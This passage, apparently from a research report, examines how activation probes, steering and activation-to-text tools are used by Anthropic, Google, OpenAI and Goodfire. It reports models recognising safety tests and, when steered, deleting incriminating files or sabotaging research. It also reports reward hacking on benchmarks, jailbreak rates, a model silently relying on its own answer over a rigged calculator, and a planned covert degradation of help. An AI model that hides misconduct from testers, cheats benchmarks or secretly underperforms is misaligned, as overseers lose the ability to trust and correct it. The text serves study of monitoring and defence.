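New business value best explains why organisations take on difficult projects. Without privacy technology, Boston couldn't have had its study, advertisers couldn't have traced some sales, and phone makers would have struggled to defend some of their AI features. Google and Apple likewise first used differential privacy to get data they had been reluctant to collect. HTTPS is the main exception, because it spread furthest even though it only reduced a risk for most websites. Browser makers created some new value by restricting features to HTTPS, but small blogs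 hardly needed those features. New value may therefore get a technique started without making it common, as Boston's experience also suggests.

Four chosen cases can't settle this. They are well known partly because of how they ended, and anyone who scores them on the six factors already knows which techniques succeeded. Six factors, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and four cases can show at most four of those combinations, so many other explanations would fit equally well. The factors also affect one another, as when wider use of HTTPS let Chrome adopt a stricter default. A hosting company that switched on HTTPS for all its existing customers on a known date would provide a cleaner test of defaults, because the customers, the benefits to them and the law would all have stayed the same.

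## Why did activation probes reach production?

Activation probes reached production mainly because they greatly reduced the computation needed for an existing safeguard. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, were already running separate language models to check conversations for dangerous requests. A probe can do much of this checking with almost no extra computation, because the main model has already computed the activations. On its own, a probe raises too many false alarms, but a developer can use it to send suspicious cases to a slower checker instead of refusing them. The developers also didn't need anyone else's permission to use probes, since they run the models themselves and employ researchers who study activations.

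### Who uses probes, and for what

Google runs probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues, whose research informed the deployment, tested probes that read the user's input but not the model's answer. They consider cyberattacks a hard case because a request to break into a server can look much like a request to secure one.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its system to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The system checks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that it guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their traffic figures come from a shadow deployment, which counts as a "no" in the adoption table. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same month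 simply as "deployment". Anthropic had therefore at least tried the finished system on real traffic by January 2026, and had probably adopted it.

OpenAI uses activation probes to monitor its own models internally. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) lists the probes as "Layer 0" of this monitoring. The layers above are a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. According to the forum post *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, OpenAI's classifiers inspect the activations at every token the model generates and escalate anything worrying. This internal use counts as adoption, although customers may never notice it.

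Goodfire, which sells tools for studying the inside of AI models, has built probes that look for reward hacking in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In reward hacking, a model gets a good score on a task by cheating, for instance by copying a memorised solution. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models on three common benchmarks. Goodfire's researchers found the signal by subtracting one average of activations from another, which is the usual way to make a steering vector. They say the probes catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. The figures come from a vendor whose product addresses the problem, and they don't show that anyone uses the probes regularly.

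### The model has already done most of the work

A linear probe needs two operations per activation, a multiplication and an addition. Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. They assume that it has 46 layers and computes 4,096 activations per token at each. A probe that reads every layer then needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832

operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion, which is roughly 21,000 times as many.

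The paper gives the wrong dimensions for Gemma 3 27B, but the error makes little difference. Google's configuration files list 62 layers with 5,376 activations each, while the paper's figure of 46 layers matches the older Gemma 2 27B. With the correct dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations and the small classifier needs 12,000 times as many. Gemma uses about 54 billion operations per token, so the classifier adds 15% to Gemma's computation and the probe adds about 0.001%.

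Several other detectors fall between these two. A developer can retrain only the last layer of the model as a classifier and reuse everything that the earlier layers computed. In self-assessment, the developer appends a short question to the conversation, asking the model whether the exchange was harmful. This also saves computation because the model has already processed the conversation, but every token of the question and the answer has to go through the whole model.

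The table gives rough costs for a conversation of 1,000 tokens with Gemma 3 27B, using the same way of counting.

| Detector | Extra computing |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on all layers | 0.001% |
| One retrained layer | 1.6% |
| Self-assessment, with a 50-token question and a one-token answer | 5% |
| Separate classifier with 4 billion parameters | 15% |
| Separate classifier as large as the model | 100% |

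Unlike a probe, self-assessment needs no labelled examples, and rewording a question is easier than retraining a classifier. But to stop a harmful answer halfway, a developer has to ask repeatedly, and ten checks during this conversation would add about 50% to the compute. A prompt that gets a model to produce a harmful answer may also get it to rate that answer as harmless. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) studies a hybrid called prompted probing. The model first processes a description of the monitoring task, and a probe then reads the resulting activations instead of relying on the model's own answer. Processing the extra text still takes far more compute than running an ordinary probe.

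In 2025 Anthropic compared several cheap detectors as the first stage of a two-stage system. The best two were a probe that keeps a moving average of its scores and a model with one retrained layer. They cut the cost by more than a factor of ten with little loss of performance. These costs are illustrative, because the true figures would have revealed commercial details of the largest model.

Counting operations also leaves out human labor. Engineers have to extract the activations from the software that serves the model, and somebody has to collect and label the training examples. But these costs don't grow with every token, so they can be very small per request for a company that answers enormous numbers of requests.

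### Anthropic's cascade

The first Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic described in 2025, were separate language models that checked prompts and answers. They reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but they added 23.7% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues say these drawbacks made the system less practical as a product. The computing costs explain why Anthropic wanted another version, though laws, incidents and customers may explain why it wanted such a safeguard at all.

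Anthropic's researchers then replaced the separate checks with a single classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. This classifier found more jailbreaks but needed 50% more compute. Next they built a cascade, in which a first classifier that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a second that needs more. Finally, they replaced the first classifier, which was still a language model, with a linear probe.

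| System | Relative computing | High-risk jailbreaks found per million test attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for prompt and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last drop in compute comes almost entirely from using a first check that needs almost no extra compute. In the cascade of two language models, the first model used about 77% of the compute, so removing it would leave 6.4 of the 27.8. That cascade passed about 10% of traffic to the second model, whereas the probe passes only 5.5%, which brings the 6.4 down to 3.5. The probe explains only part of the fall from 150, because newer models and better engineering had already cut the second classifier's compute to about a third. Anthropic estimates that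 the finished system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.

The shadow deployment ran from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. Out of every million exchanges, the probe passed about 55,000 to the second stage, and the complete system would have refused 500. If the probe had refused every exchange it flagged, it would have refused 110 times as many. Most of those exchanges would have been about something like chemistry homework, so Anthropic could hardly have shipped such a system.

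Anthropic advertises a refusal rate 87% lower than its original system's 0.38%. The table shows a smaller improvement over the previous generation, which had already reached 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The probe's main contribution was therefore to reduce computation while keeping refusals about as rare as they already were.

It also made the second stage more accurate. For an exchange that the probe escalates, the system combines both scores (before the sigmoid turns them into probabilities):

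final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the text classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7, or a 33% probability of harm. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, two text classifiers agreed with each other more closely than the probe agreed with either. The probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks through, almost matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

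The probe scores a conversation while the model is still writing, so the system can stop an answer partway through. This makes training awkward, because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. To avoid this, the researchers give each token a weight in the training error:

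w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / (sum over all tokens s of exp(z_s/τ))

Here z_t is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. If an exchange had only three scores, −4, −3 and 2, the third would receive 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty, while nearly all the penalty in a harmless exchange comes from the most confident false alarm. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

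Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk jailbreak, meaning a strategy that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Nobody found one that worked on all eight. This is a good result for a system that uses so little compute, but a count of one is too small to rank it confidently above the earlier systems, where testers found between two and thirteen high-risk jailbreaks.

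### Long prompts defeated the simplest probes

Google's researchers had a different problem because a simple linear probe averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt. People give Gemini prompts of up to about a million tokens, often containing whole codebases. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores +5 and every other token scores −1. The average is +0.2 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but almost exactly −1 in a prompt of 900,000, which is nearly what it would be without the request.

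Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt can hide a short harmful request. Taking the highest score instead avoids this, but then one mistaken score among a million harmless tokens can cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that calculates a weighted average within every run of 10 consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of those averages. With equal weights, a run inside a harmful request whose tokens each score +5 still averages +5 however long the prompt is, while a single stray token that scores +5 among nine that score −1 gives only −0.4. The averaging over short runs comes from a probe that Alex McKenzie and colleagues published in 2025. Google's team added attention, which learns which tokens should count most.

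The table compares some of the designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers prompted to classify the same requests.

| Classifier | Short harmless coding requests flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
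| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe with a simple average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Highest-score probe with 20 sets of weights | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% | 38.14% |

An older design also worked well if the researchers trained it on long prompts, but this cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations take up so much memory. At 5,000 activations per token and two bytes per activation, a million-token prompt produces 10 gigabytes of training data from a single layer. The full set didn't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so engineers had to keep moving data in and out. The selected probe was nearly as accurate after training only on short prompts.

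Because probes take little compute to train, the team could also try far more designs. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. The team tested two of them further, and the better one had an error of 2.53%. The choice of design mattered much more than the choice of starting point, but the leading designs performed too similarly for the team to say which was best.

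None of the probes beat Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21% error) on this measure. (According to the paper's text, one probe outperformed all the language models, but its main table contradicts this.) Still, the selected probe came within 0.6 percentage points of Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, which is a very good tradeoff for a company that has to check every request.

Google's researchers could also recover the lost accuracy with a cascade. Their probe clears requests that score below one threshold, flags those that score above a higher one and passes the uncertain cases to a language model. When the probe passed about 8% of requests to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a cascade can outperform Flash with roughly a fiftieth of the computation.

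The forum post *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that Google and Anthropic arrived at the same basic design, a probe followed by a language model. Their versions differ in that Anthropic reads every layer and checks prompts together with answers, while Google reads one middle layer and checks only prompts. The agreement is some evidence that the economics favour this design whatever the domain, although Google's researchers knew of Anthropic's work. They cite its 2025 comparison and tested the moving-average probe from it.

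### Why false alarms count for so much

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by giving each type of error a weight. Wrongly flagging ordinary harmless requests counts ten times as much as missing attacks, and 25 times as much as wrongly flagging harmless questions about security. Attacks are very rare, which helps justify weights that might otherwise look lax for a safeguard.

For example, suppose 1,000 of 10 million daily requests are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests will catch 900 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. If the developer cuts the false positive rate to 0.05%, there are about 5,000 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in seven is genuine. A user whose harmless request fails is likely to notice immediately and may move to a competitor, while the company may never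 learn of a missed attack.

The weight given to each kind of error partly decides which probe is selected. One of Google's designs missed no attacks in long prompts, while the selected probe missed 3.03%. It missed 2.7% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 26.25% for the selected probe, and 3.94% of attacks from automated testing, compared with 42.46%. But it flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts, and its error under Google's weights was 21.93%. Someone who cared far more about catching attackers could reasonably have preferred a probe somewhere between the two, but would have had to run many more second checks.

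A low average can also hide obvious mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when its author asked Claude Fable 5, a later and more capable Claude model, "What is protein?", the question triggered the safety filters, which switched the author to a weaker model. Anthropic later fixed this case. The cause may have been a probe, another classifier or a very cautious threshold, and a better detector wouldn't have helped much if the company had deliberately chosen to flag most of biology. A downgrade is less annoying than a refusal, so a developer has some room to set a stricter threshold.

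A silent trial like Anthropic's lets a developer calculate how many customers each possible threshold would have affected. The managers who approve the launch can then see a refusal rate and a computing cost from their own traffic. It is much harder to know how many attacks the probe missed, since nobody has a complete list of them.

### Only the company that runs the model can attach a probe

Any software company can sell a filter that reads prompts and answers, but a probe needs the activations, which exist only on the computers that run the model. A hospital that uses Claude over the internet receives only text, so it can add its own text filter but not its own probe. If Anthropic doesn't provide a probe, the hospital has to do without one or switch to a model it can run itself.

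A probe also works with only one model, because its weights are fitted to that model's activations, and the same activations mean something else in another model, even one of the same size. Developers therefore have to train a new probe for each new model, whereas they can often keep the same text filter. Retraining is a modest burden for a developer that already has the training examples. Anthropic's researchers used only about a quarter of theirs, because using more didn't improve the probe. Retraining would be a serious burden for an outside supplier that had to negotiate access to every new model before its release.

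This control spares developers most of the obstacles that slowed the Boston wage study or Google's replacements for cookies. They can switch a probe on for everyone, as a browser maker can change a default, without persuading customers to install anything or waiting for another industry to rebuild its systems. But if a developer isn't interested, hardly anyone else can add probes to its models, so a few companies decide whether closed models use them.

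Open-weight models are the exception, because any business that runs one can attach a probe. Goodfire was able to study three of them without working for the companies that trained them. But whoever runs the model can also remove the probe, and someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to keep a safeguard. Probes on open models are therefore useful mainly to operators who want to monitor their own systems, for example to detect cheating during training.

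### Researchers close to the product

The teams that built these systems worked for the companies that run the models. The Constitutional Classifiers++ paper came entirely from Anthropic, and the Gemini paper came from Google DeepMind. Tillman and Mossing were at OpenAI when they published their activation monitoring paper in April 2025, eighteen months before the company described its probe layer. OpenAI therefore had people working on the problem well beforehand, though that doesn't prove their paper led to the layer.

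The mathematics of a linear probe is simple, and much of the research was public. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information a neural network contains. Outsiders could design better probes, and some did, including one improvement that Google borrowed, the use of short-run averages. But they couldn't easily have discovered that a probe failed on Gemini's longest prompts or measured its false alarms on real customers. Google's researchers trained and tested probes partly on samples of user traffic, with personal information removed, and no university has an equivalent.

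Getting a probe into a product also took many more people than inventing one. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people by name for adding probes to Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues credit 14 people with building the infrastructure for Anthropic's probes and classifiers, and others with monitoring traffic, managing the work and attacking the system. Similarly, a small private model for Google's keyboard needed several teams of engineers. A company that only hosts somebody else's open model would probably find deploying a probe harder than training one.

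Publication could make adoption easier for the next company. The two papers explain which designs failed and describe the better ones in enough detail for a competent team to copy them, but they don't include the training examples. A company can also buy the expertise. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. It also reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a researcher who had left OpenAI and joined Goodfire.

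## Are steering and tools that translate activations into text used outside research?

Anthropic uses both in safety testing before it releases a model. It has steered several Claude models to see how they behave when they don't recognise a test. It also uses natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, to look for things a model represents internally but doesn't mention. By December 2026, its interpretability team was describing such translation tools as the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. But no frontier developer appears to have confirmed that it regularly steers a model the public uses.

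### The closest thing to a steered product

In June 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against people who might use it to build competing models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the description of this safeguard in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The safeguard would make Claude less effective, without telling the user, on requests about frontier model development, such as designing training infrastructure. Anthropic listed three example methods: changing the prompt, steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra parameters. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

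This doesn't establish that Anthropic steered anyone's answers. The company gave the three methods only as examples, so it may have used just one of the other two. Accounts also differ on whether the safeguard was already running. Anthropic wrote that it had implemented the safeguard, while Understanding AI wrote that the company "was planning" it. Anthropic gave up the secrecy after an outcry. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that the company promised to send flagged requests openly to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

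The critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the safeguard plausibly conflicted with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published principles for the model. Under the constitution, Claude should be open about any way it is failing to help. A hidden change to the prompt would have raised the same objection.

Other public uses of steering have been demonstrations or tools. In May 2024, Anthropic let people chat for a day with a version of Claude that it had altered to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge constantly. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a model whose operator can add or suppress concepts while it runs. *AI Steerability 360* (2026) describes an open-source IBM toolkit for building and comparing steering methods. These tools make steering easier to try, but they aren't evidence that anyone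 relies on it.

Three related methods also seem to have stayed in research, at least at the frontier developers. Persona vectors are directions for character traits such as flattery. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* proposes using them to monitor changes in a model's personality, and The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* describes adding a bad trait's vector during training to make the model more resistant to that trait. Activation capping moves a model's activations back into a normal range only when they leave it. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers, so that the model can't complete those answers.

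| Method | Furthest documented use | Adoption? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering during safety tests | Audits of several Claude models before release | Yes, at Anthropic |
| Natural language autoencoders | Audits of two Claude models; similar tools in production monitors | Yes, at Anthropic |
| Steering of a product's answers | Fable 5's safeguard, which may not have used it | Unconfirmed |
| Persona vectors | Research on monitoring and training | No known case |
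| Activation capping | Tests on open-weight models | No known case |
| Circuit breakers | Research on training | No known case at a frontier developer |

### How Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5

A developer learns little from a safety test if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that this may have happened in one set of 100 scenarios, which gave the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them, but in over 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

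Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress whatever the model used to recognise tests. They made some steering vectors from pairs of sentences. For one, they took the activations for a statement that the assistant is being tested in a simulated conversation and subtracted those for a statement that it is simply having a conversation. They took other vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of more interpretable components called features. One feature they used responded to fake or suspicious content. The researchers then reran the scenarios, steering the model away from one vector at a time.

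Every vector made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it start misbehaving, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Most vectors produced misconduct in 1–5% of scenarios or in none. In one case, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files, which it had emphatically refused to do before.

The highest figure comes from the most effective of several vectors and is based on eight or nine scenarios, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Steering might also have caused misconduct by damaging the model's reasoning in general. To check this, the researchers steered with ten random features at the same strength and saw no misconduct. This is good evidence against general damage for the vectors that came from features, but the random features weren't a matched control for the sentence-pair vectors, which varied in size.

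The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misconduct rose from zero to a few per cent, and in a test about financial crimes it stayed at zero. Without steering, the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. Anthropic concluded that the new model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also improved in other ways. This seems fair, though it assumes that the steering removed most of the recognition, which nobody can confirm.

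Anthropic recommended that audits of a model's internals become a standard part of testing before release, and it has followed this advice. It lists the same kind of suppression experiment in the system card for another Claude model, and its researchers steered Claude Opus 4.6 to suppress test awareness across nine safety tests. So steering counts as adopted in Anthropic's release process. Test awareness remains a problem. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, although this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

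### Turning activations into text

Researchers can use steering to test a suspicion they already have, and a natural language autoencoder can suggest new ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic built one from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token and writes a short description of them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this description and predicts the original activations.

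Nobody knows the correct description of a set of activations, so the researchers can't train the verbalizer on right answers. They train both parts to make the reconstruction close to the original:

error = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is the verbalizer's description of h

Here h is the list of activations and R is the reconstructor. The training works as follows:

1. Another Claude model summarises many snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
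2. The verbalizer then writes descriptions of new activations, and reinforcement learning rewards it for descriptions that lead to a small error.
3. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions and learns to get closer to the original activations.

The first step keeps the descriptions readable. Without it, some early runs ended in garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. The reconstructions typically account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations after this step and 60–80% by the end of training, which leaves 20–40% unaccounted for.

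The tool helped researchers investigate several puzzling behaviors during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

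In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had already worked out 491 and relied on that. References to deception appeared only when it gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't think it had planned to deceive anyone. A separate method for tracing the model's computation supported their account of where 491 came from.

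The audit also found signs that the model was aware of being tested but never said so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% of real conversations. These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model knew it was being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one description referred to a test, so sampling more tokens would have raised the percentages. In a blackmail scenario, the tool found fewer signs of awareness than the model had openly expressed.

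The descriptions also include made-up details. For a text about Korean royal records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text, and a false claim about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch.

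Running the tool takes a lot of computation. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so examining every token of a 1,000-token conversation would require generating about 500,000. A linear probe, by comparison, adds almost no computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to examine every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and real audits often involve longer ones. A production monitor built on the same idea would therefore have to use much less computation or read only a small sample.

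### Steering changes more than its target

A developer who steers a product has to know what else steering will change. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers steered each model towards one of three goals (answering harmful requests, making fewer false statements or showing less bias) and measured its behaviour on 17 datasets. Reasoning hardly changed. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, worsened most, by 76% in the worst case.

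The typical side effect was much smaller. For social behaviours and moral or political judgements, the average change was above 10% in one model and around 5% in the others. One of the three goals was to make the models more harmful, the opposite of what a safety team would want. But steering against false statements also moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right, and a developer could hardly have predicted either shift.

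One remedy is conditional steering, which changes the activations only when a check suggests the request is relevant. Siu and colleagues found that it usually kept most of the intended effect and reduced side effects, but didn't eliminate them. When they used it to stop Llama-3.1-8B from contradicting the text it was given, the model became far more biased and answered some harmful requests it would normally refuse.

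Some damage appears only when someone attacks the model. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. One of their methods is designed to preserve justified refusals. It finds one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones, then removes from the first whatever it shares with the second.

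Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the share of difficult but harmless requests it answered from 43% to 100%, and its safety score on plainly harmful requests barely moved, from 0.97 to 0.94. A developer who ran only these two tests would miss that steering also made the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. When the researchers added jailbreak prompts to the harmful requests, its safety score was 0.55 without steering and 0.30 with it. Across five methods and four models, steering lowered this score by 0.05 to 0.30.

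In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that worked well separately but caused an unrelated behaviour when added together. Hewitt set out to find such vectors, so ordinary ones may be more predictable. But a developer can't assume that doubling the strength will double the effect, and has to test each setting and each combination.

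Activation capping may avoid some of these problems because it does nothing most of the time. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, averaged a model's activations while it played each of 275 roles, such as a ghost or a lawyer, and compared them with its activations as an ordinary assistant. The difference gave them a direction, a, that measures how assistant-like the model currently is. If a has length 1 and τ is the lowest normal value, capping changes the activations x to

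x + max(0, τ − a · x) × a

Suppose the minimum score, τ, is 10. Capping leaves a token that scores 14 unchanged and adds 4 to one that scores 6, bringing it up to 10. In one long conversation, a model drifted from its assistant role and encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Capping mitigated this behavior. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful replies without making the models less capable, but they describe getting it into production as an open challenge.

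### Finding an error doesn't mean steering can fix it

A probe can find a direction in a model's activations that goes with false answers, but steering the model the other way may not correct them. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven models with 500 trivia questions. Their probes could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations just before the answer began, at six strengths. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the seven models.

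This is weaker evidence than "none in seven models" suggests. The models were small (at most 7 billion parameters) and mostly old, and the researchers steered at one position in one layer. The complete absence of successes is also a little suspicious, because in roughly 14,000 attempts to correct an answer, steering strong enough to change many answers would probably have produced a few correct ones by chance. The steering may have barely affected the answers, or turned them into nonsense.

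Still, the failure makes sense, because a general direction for truthfulness can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as who won a certain battle. At best it could make the model admit that it doesn't know, but Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers as successes. Siu and colleagues, who counted answers without false claims, found that two steering methods improved one model's score by about half but hardly changed the scores of the other two. Steering may therefore be better at changing a model's manner or willingness to answer than at changing what it knows.

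A probe remains useful when steering fails, because the developer can still look up the facts or send the request to another model.

### What prompts and fine-tuning already do

A developer who wants a model to be more cautious about medical advice can add an instruction to its prompt or fine-tune it on examples of cautious answers. Neither requires changing the software that serves the model, and prompting works even for a customer who reaches the model over the internet. Steering requires serving software that can alter activations at the right layer, for the right requests, while handling many users at once.

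| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Write an instruction | Train on examples | Compute a vector, often from a few hundred examples |
| Change to serving software | None | None for a fully retrained model | Needed |
| Extra computing per request | The instruction's tokens | Little or none | Almost none |
| Adjusting the strength | Reword and retest | Usually train again | Change one number and retest |
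| Who can do it | Anyone with access to the model | The developer, or customers it allows | Whoever runs the model |

Steering does have advantages. Goyal and Daumé needed only 256 training examples, and an operator can change a vector's strength, or switch it off, between requests. Steering at one layer of Gemma 3 27B takes 5,376 additions per token, about a ten-millionth of the model's normal computation. By comparison, a 50-token instruction adds about 5% to the computation for a 1,000-token conversation, unless the server can reuse that work. Preparing vectors may become easier still. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that vectors taken directly from single neurons in open models needed no labelled examples and steered about as well as trained ones.

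The savings don't matter much if steering works less well. In AxBench, a 2025 comparison by Stanford researchers, prompting controlled two small Gemma models better than any method that edits activations, and fine-tuning came second. The task was unusual because the models had to work a given concept into their answers even where it didn't belong. A safety team would care more about jailbreaks, where prompting is at a disadvantage because a user can persuade the model to ignore its instructions, while a steering vector is applied whatever the user writes. Even so, steering would have to be clearly better to justify new serving software and a new round of tests, and the results on jailbreaks so far are not encouraging.

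### Why audits came first

One explanation for this pattern is that experts interpret the results of an audit and mistakes don't reach users. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 audit gives this explanation some support. The researchers tuned the steering strength by trial and error, threw out transcripts that degenerated into nonsense, and checked the autoencoder's hints against training data before believing them. A company can't do any of this while a customer waits for an answer.

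But probes make mistakes that affect users too, and developers deployed them anyway. Anthropic could count its probe system's refusals before deployment and decide they were tolerable. The ways a steering vector might make answers worse are much harder to count. Mistakes in an audit can also affect users. If steering fails to bring out a model's bad behaviour, the developer may wrongly conclude the model is safe and release it to millions of people.

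Experts also seem less necessary when the output is in plain English. Anthropic tested its autoencoder on a small Claude model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The auditor, another Claude model, uncovered the motive in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools. It still failed most of the time, but if a language model can read a monitor's output, a specialist doesn't have to review every conversation. That may be why translation tools moved towards production sooner than steering did.

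For steering, the lack of good alternatives in an audit probably matters more. Telling the model that a scenario is real could easily make it more suspicious, and fine-tuning would produce a different model from the one the company plans to release. Steering lets researchers change one thing temporarily without altering the weights. That advantage largely disappears in a product, where prompts and fine-tuning already do most of what a developer wants.

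Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a large interpretability team and publishes unusually long system cards. Other developers may steer models in their own tests without reporting it, or may have tried it and found it unhelpful.

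## Can anyone verify that an activation-level safeguard works?

Nobody has an equivalent of ε for a probe or a steering vector. A developer can measure how a safeguard performed on particular data against particular attackers. For dangerous requests, these measurements are good enough to choose a design, but they are much less informative about deception because researchers often can't establish whether a model was lying. Outsiders can check very little when the developer keeps the model's weights private.

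### Tests find flaws but can't rule them out

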